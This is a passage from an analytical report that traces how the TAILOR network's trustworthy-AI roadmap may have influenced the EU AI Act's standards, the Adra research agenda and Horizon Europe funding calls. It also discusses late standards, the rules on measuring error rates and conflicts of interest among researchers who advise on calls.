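The claim about legal specialists is the university's paraphrase, while the rest follows Heintz's own words. It is also the easiest claim to dispute, because the Commission consulted an expert group that included Heintz before it drafted the Act. One could reply that advising on principles is different from checking whether a clause is technically workable. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15, which suggests that the text could have used more such checking. But lawyers' ignorance may not have caused these problems, since negotiators also make compromises that no specialist would choose.

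The Act's lack of technical detail is weak evidence for Heintz's view, because legislators left the detail out on purpose. The Act sets the results providers must achieve, and standards describe the methods, which experts can update as the technology changes. This only works if suitable methods exist or experts can develop them in time. Heintz said in 2022 that many research problems had to be solved first, and the later delays to the standards are consistent with his warning.

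Technical knowledge also cannot settle every question in an AI law. Heintz gave the example of justice, which might mean giving everyone equal resources or giving people what they need to reach the same level, and noted that philosophers had debated this for centuries. Article 9 raises the same difficulty. In *Standard Setting*, Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) ask to whom the remaining risk of a system should be acceptable. An AI researcher can estimate the risk but has no special authority to decide who should bear it. Gornet finds that even apparently technical definitions in standards involve value judgements.

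Heintz also had an interest in the outcome, because he led a research network and argued in the same article that basic research needed priority. His claims are not wrong for that reason, but they should be examined carefully.

His conclusion is most convincing for standards, where the obstacle is often money. Experts on JTC 21 receive no pay from CEN or CENELEC, and many national bodies charge a membership fee. Gornet interviewed committee members and found that large companies could send teams, while academics struggled to find time and funding. Giving researchers an "opportunity" to contribute would change little unless someone also paid for their work.

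### Late standards and later deadlines

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's deadline of April 2025 for the high-risk standards, and then a second one in August 2025. The legislators cited the delay as a reason for the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
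| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Other parts of the Act already apply, including the bans on certain practices and the rules for general-purpose models. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the new dates for a general pause.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that one of the requested standards came out that month and that the rest were still in development. The published standard covers the quality management systems that Article 17 requires of AI providers. Providers still lack harmonised standards for the duties in Articles 9 to 15, the ones closest to TAILOR's research. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers their providers to the code of practice, which does not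 give them a presumption of compliance.

The new timetable is still tight. According to *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, a news item from the civil-society project CADE, several standards were not due until April 2027. That would leave about eight months before the first high-risk deadline, whereas Pouget and colleagues suggest companies need about a year. The Commission planned non-binding guidelines in case the standards were late again. It can also adopt binding "common specifications" in place of the standards, but someone would still have to work out the technical content.

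Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus only bought time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. Whether the extra time helps depends partly on measurement. Article 15 instructs the Commission to encourage new benchmarks and measurement methods (European Commission, *Article 15*). In 2022, TAILOR's researchers complained that AI evaluation focused on performance in specific benchmarks and neglected safety and robustness.

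Suppose a standard allowed an error rate of at most 2.5%, and a laboratory found 20 errors in 1,000 test cases. The measured rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 3%, so the true rate might still exceed the limit. Narrowing the margin of error to 0.2 percentage points would take almost 19,000 cases. Even then, the result would apply only to that version of the system and to situations like those in the test. Bisconti and Galisai point out that providers update models frequently and that repeating a full evaluation each time can be too expensive.

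Reproducibility is another shared problem. TAILOR's researchers distinguished between repeating an experiment with the same data and tools, confirming its results in a new study, and reaching similar conclusions from a fresh analysis. Standards writers need a definition that works for conformity assessment, even though the same model can give different answers to the same question. Bisconti and Galisai propose that laboratories vary test conditions within set limits and check whether measured properties, such as the error rate, remain stable, without requiring individual outputs to match.

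A general standard can prescribe such a method, but it cannot set one acceptable error rate for both medical diagnosis and content moderation. Bisconti and Galisai therefore recommend general standards for methods and sector-specific standards for thresholds. Gornet also wants standards for specific uses, much as participants in TAILOR's 2021 workshop wanted developers to take context into account. She warns that standards bodies are keeping their texts general to avoid difficult value judgements, and that the main standard on trustworthiness may largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. Companies would then have to work out for themselves how to measure fairness or robustness, as they already do with ALTAI.

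## How TAILOR's priorities reached EU research funding

TAILOR's researchers wrote their roadmap mainly for the people who decide which research the EU pays for. In Horizon Europe, the Commission sets this out in work programmes, which cover several years and contain calls for proposals. A call describes a problem and the results the Commission wants, and teams of researchers and companies compete for the grants. An idea from TAILOR could reach a call in four steps:

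1. TAILOR's researchers put it in their roadmap.
2. The European networks of AI centres included it in their joint research agenda.
3. Adra, the AI, Data and Robotics Association, adopted it in the agenda that it writes for the Commission.
4. The Commission used it in a work programme and the calls within it.

There were also shortcuts, because Heintz sat on Adra's board and dealt with the Commission himself.

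### The TAILOR roadmap

The roadmap covers 2022 to 2030, well beyond the end of the project. TAILOR expected it to have a "large impact" on the Commission's strategic investments in future work programmes, according to *Contribute to the Roadmap for Trustworthy AI 2020-2030* (2022), the AI-on-Demand Platform's notice inviting comments on the draft.

The roadmap's main authors were Michela Milano of the University of Bologna and Marc Schoenauer of Inria, the French national institute for computer science. They began with a questionnaire to the leaders of TAILOR's research and innovation programmes, but received too few answers to build a complete roadmap. They then collected ideas at workshops in each of the five research programmes and at the three workshops with outside experts. More than 80 people discussed the first draft in February 2022. Only members of the TAILOR network could comment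 on that draft in writing, while the other networks and the AI, data and robotics partnership could comment on the second version.

The draft ends with these recommendations, slightly shortened:

| Area | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Methods for measuring how trustworthy a system is | Tools that audit systems continuously and correct problems |
| Science | Representations of knowledge that people can interpret; autonomous systems that combine explicit models with learning from data; benchmarks for automated AI | Adjustable autonomy; agents that model beliefs, goals and emotions; automated AI for organisations with few experts |
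| Innovation | Reusable methods that combine different kinds of AI; transparency suited to different users | "Trust by design", with legal, social and technical criteria |

Automated AI here means software that selects and configures AI methods for the user.

These are research directions without budgets or a ranking. TAILOR acknowledged in the draft that its priorities and timing needed more work, and promised a clear plan in the second and final version. It is unclear whether that version appeared. The roadmap was public by October 2022, when AIhub's *The TAILOR roadmap for trustworthy AI* (2022) told readers where to find it. In December 2024, more than three months after TAILOR ended, AI4Europe's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap 2022-2030* (2024) still presented it as the "first version". It is also unclear how much the published text differs from the draft, so the recommendations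 in the table may not match it exactly.

The roadmap was less useful to the Commission because it did not rank research priorities. The draft only separates what is urgent from what can wait, and a funder with a fixed budget needs to know what to pay for first. The Court of Auditors had criticised the EU plans for naming no research priorities.

### The joint research agenda

The networks published the first version of their joint research agenda in September 2023. *The Joint Strategic Research Agenda (SRA)* (AI-on-Demand Platform, 2023) lists six contributors: the four ICT-48 networks and two newer ones, ELSA and euROBIN. TAILOR and ELISE led the work, according to the VISION project's report on CORDIS, so TAILOR had more influence on the text than most of the other networks.

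A joint agenda carries more weight with a funder than one project's wishes. According to the European Commission's *Networks of Excellence*, the EU has invested more than €100 million in such networks, which bring together over 1,000 researchers. But the joint agenda also makes TAILOR's own contribution harder to trace, because four of the six networks had already published their own agendas, and a shared priority could have come from any of them. CORDIS reports that TAILOR's workshops with industry were also joint events, with HumanE-AI-Net among the co-organisers.

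### How Adra wrote its agenda

Five European associations for AI, data and robotics, including CLAIRE, founded Adra in May 2021 as the Commission's partner in a Horizon Europe research partnership. Adra intended its agenda for 2025–2027 to be the "principal inspiration" for the Commission's work programme. Heintz led the work on the agenda and was its editor for AI. Edward Curry was the editor for data and Nabil Belbachir for robotics.

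Heintz, Linden and Geurts (2023), in *Actionable recommendations and support for updating the SRIDA*, describe how Adra wrote it. (SRIDA is the abbreviation of the agenda's full title.)

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | Adra's board sets up a task force |
| December 2022 | First consultation of Adra's members: eight detailed replies |
| March 2023 | About 50 people discuss the main challenges at a robotics conference |
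| April 2023 | Second consultation, on a ten-page outline: seven detailed replies |
| June 2023 | National representatives comment; more than 400 people attend a webinar |
| July 2023 | More than 30 invited participants divide the writing into six priorities |
| September 2023 | Companies including ABB, BMW and Bosch discuss the draft |
| November 2023 | Adra releases the agenda |
| December 2023 | The Commission sends comments |
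| January 2024 | Planned publication of the final version |

The final version, Heintz, Belbachir and Curry's *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (2024), bears the date February 2024.

Besides Heintz, the 18 contributors to the priority chapters included Schoenauer and Freek Bomhof, both from TAILOR. Bomhof also co-wrote the report on TAILOR's public-sector workshop. The published list does not show who wrote which chapter. The editors asked the networks for their views in June 2023 and were particularly interested in the joint research agenda. Researchers working on that agenda attended the July workshop, two months before the agenda's first version came out, so Adra's contributors could hear the networks' ideas while both texts were still being written.

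Members sent only eight and seven detailed replies, so the editors and chapter writers probably had a large say in the result. The networks had less influence than one would expect from the invitations, because Heintz and his co-authors described the networks' feedback as "voluntary and sporadic" and wanted to give them a formal role next time. Some contributors also complained that the writing groups worked in isolation. These admissions are credible because Heintz, who co-wrote the account, and Schoenauer, who reviewed it, had reason to praise the process. For the same reason, their verdict that the process was inclusive deserves more caution.

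### The six priorities and TAILOR's recommendations

The release version of the *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (Heintz, Belbachir and Curry, 2023) contains six priorities, which Adra calls "big tickets". Some overlap with TAILOR's roadmap much more than others.

| Adra priority | Overlap with TAILOR's roadmap |
|---|---|
| 1. Technological foundations | Close: trust by design, automated AI, learning about cause and effect |
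| 2. Trustworthy general-purpose systems | Partial: the section on foundation models, but none of the final recommendations |
| 3. Shared frameworks for data and models | Weak: workshop participants wanted shared data and common standards |
| 4. Robots | Partial: combining explicit models with learning from data |
| 5. AI for the sciences | None among the final recommendations |
| 6. Research and tools for compliance | Close: measuring trustworthiness and auditing systems while in use |

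The sixth priority is the only one of these known to mention TAILOR by name. It lists the roadmap and the TAILOR Handbook as "relevant results" among 11 existing activities, alongside work by the OECD, the engineering association IEEE and the standards committee JTC 21. The agenda thus treats TAILOR's work as useful, but the reference does not credit TAILOR with any particular proposal.

The sixth priority resembles TAILOR's recommendations on measurement. Adra wanted metrics and labels for trustworthiness, automatic checks of legal compliance, and repeated assessment of systems that change after release. The AI Act is an obvious common cause, because companies would need such tools whether or not TAILOR had recommended them. Adra's first questionnaire had asked members which scientific challenges the coming AI and data laws would raise.

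The first priority suggests TAILOR's influence more strongly. One of its medium-term goals is AI that is trustworthy by design, which comprises safety, robustness, explainability and auditability, privacy and security, fairness, and sustainability. This list is close to TAILOR's six dimensions. Both lists ultimately come from the Ethics Guidelines, but they depart from the Guidelines in the same places. Neither includes human oversight, and both replace the broad requirement of societal and environmental well-being with sustainability. The chapter also describes moving from studying the "trustworthiness dimensions" one at a time to combining them, and finally to handling all of them together. TAILOR's draft had also made combining the dimensions a long-term goal.

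When two documents change a common source in the same ways, that is better evidence of borrowing than shared content, because groups working independently are less likely to make the same changes. The borrowing could have come through the joint research agenda, which TAILOR co-led and which is cited in a footnote to the sentence introducing the table with this list. This is the strongest sign that TAILOR's ideas entered the Adra agenda, but it does not document that they did. The footnote cites the joint agenda only as recommended further reading, and computer scientists elsewhere might also have narrowed the Guidelines to what they can measure.

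The other priorities mostly have different origins. The third and fourth reflect the data and robotics communities in the partnership. The second has much in common with TAILOR's wishes for European language models, but many people wanted such models after ChatGPT was released. The fifth is to develop AI systems that carry out scientific research with little human help, and the case for it is based on a 2023 OECD report. Some of TAILOR's more distinctive ideas barely appear in the chapter on foundations. The closest it comes to TAILOR's idea of agents that model people's beliefs and emotions is a brief mention of "understanding intent".

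### From the agenda to the calls

The Commission uses the partnership's agendas when it writes calls. In a 2022 call on CORDIS, the topics for bidders included research "prioritised in the latest SRIDA". Bidders also had to explain how they would complement existing networks, including those from the ICT-48 call, so new projects had to fit around TAILOR.

However, the call is not evidence that TAILOR's findings had reached the Commission. The latest agenda was probably the edition of September 2020, the month TAILOR started. Milano and Barry O'Sullivan, the vice-chair of the expert group, were both among the agenda's editors. TAILOR's researchers later studied that edition when preparing their own roadmap. Some ideas that seem to have passed from TAILOR to Adra may therefore have come from the partnership originally.

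Heintz claimed a more direct influence in an interview published in September 2023 by WASP, the Swedish research programme whose graduate school he directs. He described TAILOR as a "consultative group" to the Commission that also had indirect influence through Adra. He led the Adra working group that advised on calls in Cluster 4, the part of Horizon Europe that covers digital technology, industry and space. For the calls current at the time, he said, "we received an entirely new call based on what we believed was needed".

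Heintz did not name the call in the interview, and it remains unidentified, so nobody can compare its text with the roadmap or the Adra agenda. "Current calls" in September 2023 most likely meant the 2023–2024 work programme. According to Heintz and colleagues, this programme covered explainable and robust AI, efficient trustworthy AI, compliance tools, and collaboration between people and machines, all of which TAILOR cared about. It also covered data management and autonomous robots, which interested other Adra members more.

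If the call belonged to that programme, it cannot have come from the agenda for 2025–2027, which Adra had not yet released. The working group must then have persuaded the Commission some other way, such as in meetings or written advice. Heintz's statement is first-hand evidence that Adra influenced a call. It is much weaker evidence that TAILOR did, because "we" referred to a group that represented all of Adra. The group's written advice and an early draft of the work programme could show whether the call was new and whose idea it was.

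Two 2026 calls on CORDIS partly overlap with the Adra agenda. One is for a network that applies AI to agricultural science and pollution research, which fits the fifth priority. However, the call belongs to RAISE, a planned virtual institute for AI in science, so its more immediate origin is a Commission initiative. The other is for a project that connects leading European AI laboratories and must work with the existing networks of excellence. Adra's editors had recommended that Europe keep building such networks. Two calls are too few to establish whether the 2025–2027 programme follows Adra's six priorities. That would require comparing all its AI calls with the agenda.

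Funded projects are limited as evidence in the same way. HaDEA's *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026) describes six projects funded through HaDEA, an EU agency that manages research grants. One, FAITH, is developing a way to assess trustworthiness throughout a system's life, and another, HumAIne, combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Both would fit well in TAILOR's roadmap. HaDEA mentions neither TAILOR nor Adra and traces the projects to the general European approach to AI, which is older than both.

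### What shared authors can prove

Heintz coordinated TAILOR, led the editing of the Adra agenda and headed the working group on calls. He could have used these roles to pass on TAILOR's priorities, but neither they nor his seat on the expert group show which ideas he passed on. He shared the editing with two colleagues from other fields, consulted a reference group of ten and needed the board's approval.

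Commission staff attended the July workshop, and the editors revised the agenda in response to the Commission's comments. When a later work programme resembles the agenda, it is therefore unclear whether the Commission followed Adra's advice or Adra wrote down what the Commission already planned to fund. Adra had good reason to do the latter, since funders are unlikely to follow advice that ignores their plans.

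Draft versions could help to separate these explanations. Linden (2025), in *Actionable recommendations and support for updating the SRIDA 2*, reports that the coordinators use editing software with version control. If the version history from 2023 still exists, it might show who introduced the list of trustworthiness properties and whether a given priority was in the text before the Commission commented. A passage that came from TAILOR's roadmap, remained after the Commission's review and reappeared in a call would meet the test for documented uptake.

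### Advising on calls and bidding for them

Researchers who advise on calls for proposals may later apply for the funding. They can steer a call towards their own strengths, or start preparing a bid before their competitors know the subject. This risk is hard to avoid entirely, because the people who understand a field best usually work in it. If the Commission excluded everyone who might bid, it would lose most of its expert advice.

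Both TAILOR and Adra recommended measures that would benefit their own members. The first objective of TAILOR's roadmap, as summarised by CORDIS, was to strengthen and enlarge the network of research centres. Adra's editors called continued support for such networks essential for Europe's future. They may well be right, and they also criticised the existing networks as too broad and poorly aligned. Still, the Commission should give more weight to such recommendations from people who do not stand to receive the grants.

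The writing of the agenda also depended on EU money. Horizon Europe funds Adra-e, a project that supports the partnership. Within Adra-e, Linköping University led the work on the agenda and Inria staff took part, so the EU was paying two of TAILOR's leading partners to help advise it on future research spending. This was the grant's openly stated purpose and is no sign of misconduct. The grant came from a 2021 call, so it cannot have been a reward for the agenda. It is an open question whether TAILOR's leading partners later did unusually well in calls that match Adra's priorities. Comparing their success in those calls with their success in others, using grant records, could answer it.

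The section on conflicts of interest in Linden's report discusses how companies, governments and universities want different things. Linden, who works at Linköping and helped coordinate the agenda, proposes structured discussion, transparent decisions and repeated consultation, with editors who make sure that no group dominates. These measures help to balance competing views, but they do not require contributors to declare which calls they expect to bid for, or to step aside when the group discusses those calls.

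Some protection comes from outside Adra, because the Commission decides on the final text of a call and independent experts evaluate the bids. Adra also published its outline and presented it at an open webinar, which reduced the head start of those who had written it. But access to the process was unequal. Heintz said that many researchers do not know they can influence major calls, and that anyone who wants to do so must always be available. Large institutions can manage that more easily than small ones. A public register of contributors' interests and their advice on each call would let outsiders check who had shaped a call and who won it. It would also let them find the call that Heintz described.
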